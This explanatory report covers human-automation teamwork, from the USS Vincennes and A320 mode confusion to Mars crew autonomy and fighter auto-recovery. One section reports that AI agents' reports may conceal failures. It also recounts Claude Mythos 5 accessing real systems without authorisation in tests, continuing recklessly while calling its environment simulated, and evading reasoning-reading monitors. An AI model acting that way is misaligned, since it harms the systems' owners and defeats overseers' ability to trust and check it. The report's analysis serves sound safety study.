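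### AI agents that run for hours

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal, such as editing files or sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents recreate the problem Bainbridge described. It cites evidence that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Experienced software developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

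A problem is probably harder to diagnose after an agent has been running for a long time, because the person taking over has more to reconstruct. If an agent takes 600 steps in an afternoon, someone who spends 20 seconds on each will need more than three hours to review them. Noticing the problem may take even longer. It is hard to miss an autopilot disconnecting, but an agent can carry on after a mistake without raising an alarm, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that its reports may conceal failures.

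However, many agents work where waiting is safe. A developer who finds an error in a separate copy of some software can stop the agent and spend a week finding the cause. There is less time when the agent can do something irreversible, such as make a payment, delete the only copy of a file or operate equipment. The harm may then be done before anyone starts to take over, even in a short run.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on automation research and early studies of agents, but did not measure how well people take over after long runs. Researchers could test this by stopping agents at different points, with a hidden error in some cases, and timing how long people take to find the error and continue the work correctly.

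## What goes wrong when the situation is ambiguous?

The world, the machine, the event or the goal may be ambiguous, and a team tends to fail differently in each case. The table gives examples from an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist works with a self-adjusting ventilator.

| What is ambiguous | Example | How the team tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The world: data conflict or are missing | One sensor shows low oxygen and another shows a normal level | It settles on one account early and fits later data to it |
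| The machine: what it is doing and why | The ventilator speeds up, perhaps because of the patient and perhaps because of a setting | The person gives a command that has an unexpected effect, or does not see a need to intervene |
| The event: nothing in training or procedures fits | The patient deteriorates in a way that matches no known complication | It follows the nearest familiar procedure |
| The goal: no option is clearly right | A drug would protect the heart but might damage the kidneys | The person and the machine weigh the harms differently, and nobody notices |

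More data mainly helps with ambiguity about the world. A third oxygen sensor would probably show which of the first two is faulty, but no sensor can determine how much kidney damage is worth accepting to protect a patient's heart.

### The world: USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was climbing normally on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and its crew believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

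*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the official US inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the identification codes they transmitted, but people had to decide what kind of aircraft each one was.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
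|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A civilian-type code throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing past 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its airway, 3 to 4 miles from the centre line | Turning into an attack position |

The military code may have been a real signal from a different aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. He had to move the query area by hand, so his equipment kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

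The operator announced a possible F-14 to the rest of the team, and several people later recalled seeing the code or hearing the report. Repetition like this can make one piece of evidence seem like several. In an invented example, a crew thinks there is a 20% chance that an aircraft is a fighter, then receives a code that is four times as likely to come from a fighter as from an airliner. The code raises the probability to 50%. If three people report the same reading and the crew treats their reports as independent, it will wrongly put the probability at 94%.

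In the last minute, a petty officer who was keeping the commanders informed repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. Fogarty could not fully explain this. The petty officer may have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one account unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

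The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude, so he could not see the error. His air-warfare adviser had a small altitude readout at his own console but passed on the reports without checking it. The captain was mostly occupied with the boats and had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. This does not justify trusting such systems in general, since the Patriot missile system misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003. Even correct data would have left some ambiguity, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and air routes. The airliner also did not answer the ship's warnings, which could have meant an attack or a busy crew who were not listening to the emergency frequency.

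Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the captain would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a threat. In terms of the threshold rule, Crowe believed the probability of an attack was high enough to justify firing even without the descent.

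The crew of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Some of them thought it was an airliner, and their captain judged that it was no threat. But the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, so he risked less by treating it as harmless than the captain of the Vincennes would have.

### The machine: mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine interprets commands and what it does by itself. A mode error occurs when a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that such errors have become harder to avoid because automated systems also change modes by themselves, for example when an aircraft reaches a preset altitude. The pilot therefore has to keep track of mode changes that nobody in the cockpit commanded.

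The same action can also select different modes at different moments. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore, India, in which the pilot chose a lower target altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, the change put the aircraft into a mode that reduced the engines to idle and ignored altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

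To find out how well pilots understand modes, Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long flight in a Boeing 737 simulator. Fourteen had experience of flying the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. Before take-off, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, pilots have to disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push the levers forward again after they pull them back. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly, so they had the knowledge but had not applied it. Of the four who answered correctly, one did not know why the step was necessary.

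The pilots only described this procedure, and in a real aircraft some might have noticed the levers moving. But an aborted take-off leaves little time to work out why the engines are speeding up again.

Mode confusion probably also caused the Strasbourg crash mentioned earlier (Air Inter 148). The A320's pilots used one knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, and a button to switch between the two. The same window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", with a label nearby indicating the mode.

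The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute on an approach that called for about 800, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993). It had been flying level at 5,000 feet, and it struck a mountain at about 2,620 feet, at night and in zero visibility. The descent took about 45 seconds, when it would have taken about three minutes at the correct rate. Eighty-seven people died and nine survived.

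According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the captain remarked about 30 seconds into the descent that it needed watching. By then the aircraft had lost roughly 1,600 feet instead of 400. Seven weeks earlier, in another A320, the same captain had noticed that the aircraft was descending too steeply and had overridden the autopilot (Commission of Investigation, 1993). He could evidently recognise and stop such a descent. On the Strasbourg approach, however, both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway after a late change of plan.

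Investigators thought a mix-up between the modes was quite probable but could not prove it. They could not rule out a faulty button or a corrupted setting, although they thought both were very unlikely. The two pilots had little experience with the A320 and communicated poorly, so the display was at most one of several causes.

If the crew did confuse the modes, the autopilot was following its settings, and a system that looked for faults would have found none. The manufacturer later changed the display to show all four digits of the descent rate, so that "-3300" is easy to tell apart from "-3.3".

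### The event: nothing fits

The Vincennes crew's equipment and training were also poorly suited to the event they faced. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its aircraft identification tools mainly for the open ocean. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf area, some from an airport only minutes from the ship. Fogarty recommended that missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers.

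When no procedure fits, a team often uses the closest one it has. Software can encourage this by reporting high confidence in a poor explanation. Suppose a diagnostic program can diagnose only two faults, a leak and a blocked valve, and starts by assigning them equal probability. A new kind of fault then produces readings that would occur in one leak in 1,000 and one blockage in 100,000. The program reports a 99% probability of a leak, because the readings are 100 times as likely with a leak as with a blockage. An operator who sees only the 99%, and not how rarely a leak produces such readings, would start the wrong repair.

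More data may make this worse, because if the next readings also fit a leak slightly better than a blockage, the program's confidence in a leak will rise further. The program would be more useful if it also reported how well its best explanation fits the readings. A poor fit would not identify the new fault, but it would give the operator a reason to stop following the leak procedure.

Image classifiers can fail in a similar way on objects unlike those in their training data. Many divide 100% confidence among a fixed list of categories, so even an unfamiliar object receives a label, sometimes with high confidence. A classifier that has learned only "truck" and "tank" might label a combine harvester as a tank with 95% confidence, even if it has a good record on trucks and tanks.

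People sometimes do better because they can look for information that no procedure mentions, as the Fukushima operators did when they powered sensors with car batteries. But this takes time and knowledge of the equipment, and a spacecraft crew with an unanticipated fault may be short of both.

### The goal: no right answer

After an explosion, a medic may have to choose between treating a badly injured person who will probably die anyway and treating a less injured person who is likely to survive with prompt care. Two competent medics could disagree even if they had the same facts and agreed on the chances of survival, so a designer cannot simply train a decision aid on correct answers.

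Summerville and colleagues (2026) tried to align the aid with the person instead. Their approach uses the attributes that influence someone's decisions, which might include a medic's willingness to take risks, rather than training the software to copy past behaviour. In their first study, set in a mass-casualty scenario, the degree of alignment between decision makers predicted trust across six attributes. The second study used more realistic medical details and added two types of decision algorithm. Alignment again predicted people's trust in the AI, as well as their willingness to use it.

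These results are about trust and do not establish that patients would be better off. When there is no correct answer, researchers also cannot use accuracy to judge whether the trust is well calibrated. A reasonable substitute would be to test whether the aid applies the medic's priorities consistently and gets the underlying facts right, such as each patient's chance of survival.

Alignment may also make the aid less useful as a check. If a medic gives too little weight to elderly patients, an aid that matches the medic will do the same, and the medic may take its recommendations as confirmation. Patients might receive different care depending on whose attributes the aid uses. A hospital could avoid this by aligning the aid with an agreed policy, but Summerville's results suggest that medics who disagree with the policy would trust the aid less.

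People may also feel less responsible for a hard choice when a machine advises them. Schelble and colleagues (2026) found that advice from an AI in ethically difficult decisions was associated with less stress and a weaker sense of responsibility than advice from a person, even though participants thought the AI advisers performed worse. Less stress could help a medic think clearly, but a medic who feels less responsible may be less inclined to ask whose values the recommendation reflects.

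### When an AI misreads its own situation

A language model can write a clear explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Explanations can therefore make people agree with a machine more often without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose an operator repeatedly chooses between two options, and the machine's explanations persuade them to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones. Agreement rises by eight cases, but the number of correct decisions stays the same. A manager who measured only how often operators accepted the advice would conclude that the explanations were helping.

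An AI agent can also be misinformed about its surroundings. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

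The AI model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. When Anthropic gave separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The Vincennes crew also interpreted new information in light of what they already believed.

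The comparison has limits, because the model may not have been simply confused. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, since that explanation relied too much on what the models had written.

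Anthropic later tested automated monitors on the incidents, having them check the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A person supervising the model only by reading its explanations could easily make the same mistake. Evidence from outside the model, such as a record of its network connections, would be a better check.

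### When machines reduce ambiguity

Machines can also make a situation much clearer by combining measurements that a person would struggle to compare in time. A ground proximity warning system uses an aircraft's height above the ground, its speed and other data to warn of an imminent collision with terrain. The FAA began to require the system in 1975. It reports that in the five years before then, US airlines had an average of 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. From 1979 they had none except one in 1985 and two in 1989. Other safety improvements may have contributed, but such a large fall is good evidence that the system helped.

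Air Inter 148 did not have a ground proximity warning system. French rules did not require one, and the airline's tests of early versions in the 1970s had produced many nuisance alarms. The airline later began buying improved systems but had not yet installed any on its A320s. A warning might have alerted the crew that they were too low, even if they never discovered the mode error.

Combining data helps most when the sources fail independently. If two altimeters each have a typical random error of 100 feet, their average has a typical error of about 70 feet. If a common fault makes both read 500 feet too high, the average is also 500 feet too high, and their agreement makes the error more convincing. A system that displays only the average can also hide a disagreement that the operator needs to know about. On Air France 447, for example, the computers detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent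 but did not display this to the crew.

The system also has to match each measurement to the right object and get the result to whoever is deciding. Aegis matched the measurements for Flight 655 correctly, since its combined record for the flight never included the military code. That code appeared only on a separate display, which did not always link signals to a particular aircraft. But the captain's large screen did not show the altitude, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding it.

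Ground proximity warnings work well partly because height and speed largely show whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Radar could show that Flight 655 was climbing, but not what its pilot intended. Fogarty thought that only seeing an unknown aircraft could confirm whether it was an airliner or a possible attacker, and the Vincennes had no fighter nearby to send.

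## What changes in spaceflight when experts on Earth cannot help in time?

People on Earth do most of the work of running the International Space Station (ISS). On a journey to Mars, where a question and its answer could together take 44 minutes to travel, the crew and onboard software would have to do the urgent part of that work themselves. The crew would also have few spare parts and no quick way home.

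### How mission control runs the station

During the day, more than 80 specialists on the ground support the station. In *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues describe 15 to 20 system experts in the front room of mission control in Houston. Others work in back rooms and in an engineering centre called the Mission Evaluation Room. They watch the station's data, find faults, work out the causes and send commands. When astronauts carry out a complicated procedure, ground staff follow along and often read out the steps.

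Astronauts do not usually see most of the data that controllers on the ground monitor. *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues) adds that controllers sometimes change the station's settings, without the crew knowing, to test an idea about a fault. So by design, astronauts are neither kept informed about most faults nor involved in handling them.

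*Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022) compared this ground team with a likely Mars crew of four. The controllers and engineers had a combined 660 or so years of experience with specific systems, while the four astronauts would have about 91 years of relevant work. These totals exaggerate the gap, since an antenna expert is little help with a faulty pump. But a controller studies one system in depth and uses that knowledge constantly, while an astronaut trains on nearly 20 subjects, from electrical power to photography, and may have forgotten much of it by the time something breaks.

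### What a delay takes away

Apollo crews waited about 3 seconds for a signal to reach Earth and a reply to come back. Parisi and colleagues expect 4 to 14 seconds on Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme. The extra seconds presumably come from relaying and processing the signals, since the distance to the Moon hasn't changed. Near Mars the delay can reach 22 minutes each way. When the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, it blocks all communication for about two weeks, or up to three according to NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025).

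*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) sets out which jobs move from the ground to the crew as the delay grows.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew has to do without live help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 s | Very little | The space station today |
| About 3 s | Pilot the craft | Apollo 11's manual landing |
| 5–10 s | Carry out complex tasks | A spacewalk, or an ultrasound scan with the doctor on Earth |
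| 1–5 min | Make urgent decisions | Restarting a critical system that has shut down |
| About 10 min | Manage the whole craft | Diagnosing a dangerous fault of unknown cause |

Even a delay of a few seconds matters when people have to check that they have understood each other. After the explosion on Apollo 13, mission control read out a four-line list of steps, and an astronaut read them back in three parts, waiting for confirmation each time. The signals for those three confirmations would take about 9 seconds to travel at Apollo's delay, 42 seconds at the longest delay expected for Artemis, and more than two hours when Mars is farthest from Earth. Controllers would therefore have to send complete written instructions, and a crew that found a line unclear would have to interpret it alone.

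For a Mars crew, Parisi and colleagues allow 20 minutes for data to reach Earth, 15 minutes for experts to work on the problem and 20 minutes for their answer to travel back. By then, the data behind the answer is nearly an hour old. With these delays, Earth can help only with faults that can wait more than about 55 minutes, plus the time the crew needs to act on the advice.

The boundaries in the table are informed guesses, and there is least evidence about the delays that crews will meet first. Parisi and colleagues reviewed 22 papers containing 32 sets of results. Twenty-eight of these used delays like those on a Mars mission, and only one used a delay like those expected on Artemis. That one studied drone pilots and air traffic controllers, who found a five-second delay less acceptable than a one-second delay. Four papers examined problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, but all of them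 used five minutes each way and none tested 22 minutes.

### A cooling failure, replayed on the way to Mars

On 11 December 2013, software automatically shut down a pump on one of the International Space Station's two cooling loops because the fluid in the loop had become too cold. The shutdown put about half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating, and people had to do nearly all of the work that followed.

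Within minutes the ground team began a pump restart procedure that they had to complete in the first few hours. Other controllers worked out which systems to move to backup cooling and which to switch off. After half an hour they realised the loop was still too cold, although they had commanded a valve to send the fluid around the cooling equipment. Engineers began searching the valve's history and manufacturing records, which existed only on the ground. The team tried workarounds for several days, but astronauts eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk. The crew had mostly carried on with their normal work until they began preparing for the spacewalk.

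In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reconstructed this timeline and then imagined it on a spacecraft bound for Mars, with four astronauts and a 20-minute communication delay. The crew would first face more than 30 alarms from several systems in 30 minutes and have to recognise that a single cooling fault had caused them.

The crew would also have to diagnose the problem, because controllers would not send test commands to a spacecraft whose present condition they could not see. If the crew assumed that the valve had responded to its command, they might think the loop was safe while it circulated fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak.

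Leaving the pump off after the fault overheats equipment, but running it may freeze the loop. The crew would have to restart the pump and reduce the heat load at the same time, without waiting for instructions. If they had a spare pump, they would later have to do the spacewalk without anyone on Earth talking them through it.

In the replay, the crew gets through the first two hours, an outcome Parisi and colleagues call optimistic. The first useful advice from Earth could arrive after about 55 minutes. That is too late for the early decisions, because the crew would already need to have started the pump procedure, but early enough to help with a repair that took days in 2013. The delay is therefore most dangerous in about the first hour, and a design that gives the crew more time before equipment overheats could be as valuable as one that helps them think faster.

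The replay is an analysis on paper, and no crew has tried to carry it out. It also takes a fault from a station built for ground control and applies it to a craft that engineers have yet to design. Those engineers could store the valve's records on board, add an independent check of its position and automate the switch to backup cooling. But automatic protection, including the run-time assurance monitors described earlier, needs a limit that designers know in advance. In this case, the software could detect that the loop was too cold but could not find the cause.

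### How often a crew would face an urgent fault

Between 2001 and 2019, the International Space Station had 33 urgent, unexpected incidents of unknown cause, or about 1.7 a year. Valinia and colleagues report a rate of 3 to 4 a year in the station's first six years, when its equipment was new. They argue that a Mars mission of two or three years would fall entirely within such an early period.

Apollo's record was worse. Vera (2025) reports in *From Space to Street* that its missions had 35 significant incidents, or about 3 each, although no mission lasted two weeks. Buckland and colleagues report at least one on 10 of the 11 crewed missions. The rate evidently depends heavily on the spacecraft and what its crew is doing, so the station's average is only a rough guide to a new vehicle.

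If faults arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rate × time). At the station's average of 1.7 faults a year, the expected number in nine months is 1.7 × 0.75, or about 1.3, and the chance of at least one is 72%.

| Assumption | Expected urgent faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months at 1.7 a year | 1.3 | 72% |
| Nine months at 3 to 4 a year | 2.3–3.0 | 89–95% |
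| Eighteen months at 3 to 4 a year | 4.5–6.0 | About 99% or more |
| Three years at 1.7 a year | 5.1 | 99% |

NASA has published quite different figures for the transit to Mars. Valinia and colleagues put the chance at more than 50%, which they describe as conservative. NASA's later study of crew size led to a figure of more than 99%. Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues (2024) reported that study in full in *Trade Space Analyses*. NASA's summary of the study bases the 99% figure on the station's history but does not give the rate.

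The probability would exceed 99% in nine months only if the rate were above 6 a year, more than three times the station's average. The study may have counted a broader class of events. Its definition covers unforeseen failures that could cause the loss of the crew or the mission and leave little time to respond, which differ slightly from incidents needing urgent diagnosis. It may also have used the higher rate of the early years and included the journey home, which together would give about 99%.

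For planning, the chance of a failure matters less than how well the crew deals with it. NASA's study estimated the risk of losing the crew or the mission if astronauts responded successfully to 90%, 95%, 98% or 99.985% of these failures. At the first three rates, the risk was above 1%, which NASA classes as very high. It fell below 0.1% only at 99.985%, or about one unsuccessful response in 6,700.

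The lower fault rate would not change this conclusion much. With 1.3 expected faults and a crew that handles 98% of them, the chance of at least one unsuccessful response is still about 2.5%. NASA also could not easily show that a crew had reached a 99.985% success rate. To be 95% confident from simulations alone, it would need to see about 20,000 faults in a row handled successfully. NASA could more realistically reduce the number of faults that a single wrong response can turn into a disaster.

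A faster journey would help somewhat. Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* that missions of under 400 days would have two to three times fewer failures than currently planned missions, which last up to 1,000 days. At the station's average rate, the expected number of urgent faults would fall from about 4.7 to 1.9. The chance of at least one would fall only from 99% to 84%, so the crew would still have to prepare for one.

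NASA tracks this problem as one of about 30 formal risks to people in space. Most of the others concern harm to astronauts' bodies or minds, while this one is essentially that the crew will be unable to keep the spacecraft working. NASA's page on the risk is titled *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* (EIHSO). The risk was formerly called the Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture (HSIA). Buckland and colleagues reported in 2022 that NASA rated it red, meaning high, for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days. The current page gives no rating.

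### How many people, and what they need to know

A larger crew could bring more of mission control's expertise along. NASA's study estimated that a crew traveling to Mars would need more than six astronauts to complete as many hours of work as four do on the station, because the crew would take over tasks now done on the ground.

Without timely help from Earth, astronauts would have to take over work that mission control does during a spacewalk. In *Assessing the Number of Crew for Mars Against Trade Space Parameters*, Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues (2024) modeled two astronauts orbiting Mars who do this work for two colleagues on the surface. One of the two combined three controllers' roles and had an average workload score of 42 when everything went smoothly and 52 when one complex problem arose. The researchers class any score over 40 as unacceptably high, and they concluded that two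 people could not give adequate support. However, they based the model on a space station spacewalk, and a slower pace or more automation could reduce the workload.

In *Expertise and Training Considerations for Crew Complement to the Mars Vicinity*, Cannon and Sapp start from what a crew must know instead of how much work it has to do. They distinguish three levels of expertise. Operators can live safely on board and follow emergency procedures, and specialists can also handle less urgent warnings. Leads can work beyond the procedures when something unforeseen fails, as the cooling fault would have required.

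| Crew in Mars orbit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Eight | Two leads for every core system, with lighter combinations of duties |
| Six | Two leads for every core system |
| Five | Only one lead for steering and propulsion |
| Three | One lead per system, and no emergency spacewalk while colleagues are on the surface |

Cannon and Sapp recommend five to eight people in orbit and regard three as a high-risk minimum. If the one person who understood the cooling system fell ill, nobody could take over without substantial retraining. Including the crew on the surface, Cannon and Sapp's total is 6 to 14 people, so the four astronauts in the cooling replay would be fewer than even their riskiest option.

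More training would not remove the need for this many crew members. Everyone's training fits into about two years, even in a crew of three, where each person needs roughly 2,250 hours. The tighter limit is how many systems one person can master, which Cannon and Sapp based on experts' judgement. They also assume that the spacecraft will have much more automation than today's and an information system good enough for in-depth troubleshooting. Their crew estimate therefore already depends on capable machine support.

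### Two assistants for crews

Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and resolve faults in life-support systems. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory test in which 12 people each worked on five simulated faults with the assistant and five without it. With Daphne-AT, they resolved more faults in less time and reported a lower workload.

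Participants' overall situation awareness scores did not change significantly with the assistant, although they reported better understanding and less demand on their attention. The overall score is understanding plus available attention, minus the demand on attention. Participants may have paid less attention when the assistant was helping, which would offset the gains, or 12 people may have been too few to detect an improvement. The scores also reflect how aware participants felt, which can differ from how much they knew.

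Sixteen astronaut-like participants then used Daphne-AT during four 45-day missions in the Human Exploration Research Analog, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where volunteers live as if on a space mission (Josan, 2024, *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*). *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) compares their trust with that of the laboratory participants, whom it describes as novices recruited from university students.

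| Participants | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory novices, working alone | 30.7 | 2.8 |
| Astronaut-like crews, working alone | 26.0 | 3.0 |
| Astronaut-like crews, in groups of four | 30.6 | 3.1 |

The astronaut-like participants seem to have trusted the assistant, Daphne-AT, less than the novices did when they worked alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 13 points less trust to 3 points more. The two groups also differed in where they worked and how long they had been isolated, so even a clear difference would not have shown that expertise caused it. Lower trust would be an improvement if the novices trusted Daphne-AT too much, but nobody can judge that from trust scores alone. The comparison does not cover whether the experienced crews resolved more faults with the assistant, which matters more for a mission.

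Harmony is a voice assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model far behind current ones. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested it with seven people before and during a two-week stay at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. The 15 situations they asked it about ranged from making pancakes with dehydrated ingredients to treating hypothermia.

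The seven participants rated the experience of using Harmony positively in every session, but their average confidence in its answers was only about 66%. On average, 71% of them were satisfied with its first answer to a question. Two were satisfied with the first answer about a water supply problem and three with the first answer about hypothermia, while all seven were satisfied with the first answers about pancakes and exercise. Either Harmony did worst on some of the questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone, or the participants were sensibly more demanding about those questions. The study measured their opinions of the answers, not whether the answers were correct.

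Participants' sense of control over Harmony and their belief in its content declined over the sessions. But the sessions also became more tiring and moved outdoors, so the cause is unclear. The crew used an online version of the model because it gave faster and more relevant answers than the version Hilgers and colleagues had first installed on a computer. Near Mars, an assistant that depended on servers on Earth would have the same delay as mission control.

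Groups this small can reveal that an interface is confusing, and they can detect a large benefit when each person works both with and without the assistant, as in the Daphne-AT experiment, but they cannot show that a crew will almost always succeed. Even if all 12 laboratory participants had resolved all five faults with Daphne-AT, the true success rate could still have been as low as about 95%. At that rate, NASA's study puts the risk of losing the crew or mission in its highest category. The 95% figure also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it pools all 60 attempts as if they were independent, and attempts by the same person are not.

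### Artemis II and the tools NASA wants

The Artemis II crew flew their Orion spacecraft by hand several times in April 2026, although automated systems do most of its piloting, as Aerospace America notes. Hours after launch, Victor Glover steered Orion towards and away from the rocket's discarded upper stage. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) describes this as Orion's first manual flight. The exercise lasted about 70 minutes, and an automated engine burn then moved Orion safely away, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*. On the fourth day, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns at the controls for 41 minutes to compare two thruster modes, NASA reports. Carreau's *Earth-bound Artemis Crew Tests Spacesuits, Manual Piloting Control* reports that the crew tested manual control again on the way home.

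These were planned tests in which the crew knew what to expect, so they are better evidence of how Orion handles than of how astronauts would take over in an emergency. The crew and mission control also divided the work as before. When a fault light blinked during a check of the toilet on the first day, mission control examined the data and worked through the problem with the crew.

NASA has begun looking for tools that would let a crew do more of this alone. It asked US organisations what they could offer, with replies due in February 2026, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* reports. This was a request for information and not an offer of contracts. The agency wants software that can:

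- detect faults from live data and suggest causes, including how uncertain each one is;
- predict what will fail next and how soon;
- write new repair procedures and check them;
- explain its reasoning to a crew under pressure, using limited computing power.

NASA is evaluating such technology partly on data from station systems, including power distribution, urine processing and carbon dioxide removal. Software that predicts how soon something will fail would have helped with the cooling fault, because the crew had to know which equipment would overheat first. Vera also wants astronauts to contribute their own observations and theories, and to be able to stop the automation from acting.

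New repair procedures are probably the riskiest item on the list. For the space station, engineers on Earth debate an improvised procedure before anyone carries it out. A Mars crew with half an hour to act would have to judge a machine's procedure for a fault that neither the crew nor the machine's designers had foreseen. Staged tests on the ground could show how often such procedures work on known faults, but the crew would still need a way to try the first steps without worsening the damage.

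## When should an aircraft be able to overrule its crew?

An aircraft should be able to overrule its crew when a crash is seconds away, the crew probably won't act in time, and a needless intervention would do little harm. A system on fighter jets meets these conditions and has saved at least a dozen pilots. A system on the Boeing 737 MAX did not meet them, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

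### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged fighter into the ground because they have passed out under high g-forces, lost track of which way is up or become fixated on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so in September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

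The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It flies this manoeuvre only when the path is about to come too close to the ground, then returns control once the aircraft is safe. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the software, according to Defence Blog.

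A rough calculation shows why the system waits so long. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, with its wings level. It loses 125 metres of height every second, and a 5 g pull-up takes about 210 metres. To give the pilot two seconds to respond, a warning would have to sound at about 460 metres, plus a safety margin. Fighter pilots may well dive to that height on purpose and pull out unaided, so many of the warnings would be false. Acting at the last moment avoids most of these false alarms but leaves no time for anyone to approve the manoeuvre.

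The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, likewise says that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because pilots would distrust a system that kept interrupting their low flying, and might switch it off.

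The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because its count is more recent. Nobody can be sure that all these pilots would have crashed without the system, but some clearly could not have saved themselves. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under g-forces before the system pulled the F-16 up. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such deaths is harder to check because it depends on crashes that did not happen.

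Pilots could also rely on the system too much. When Lyons and colleagues surveyed F-16 pilots about it in 2017, less experienced pilots trusted it about as much as experienced ones but reported a greater tendency towards complacency. A pilot who took more risks at low level because of the system would lose some of its benefit.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

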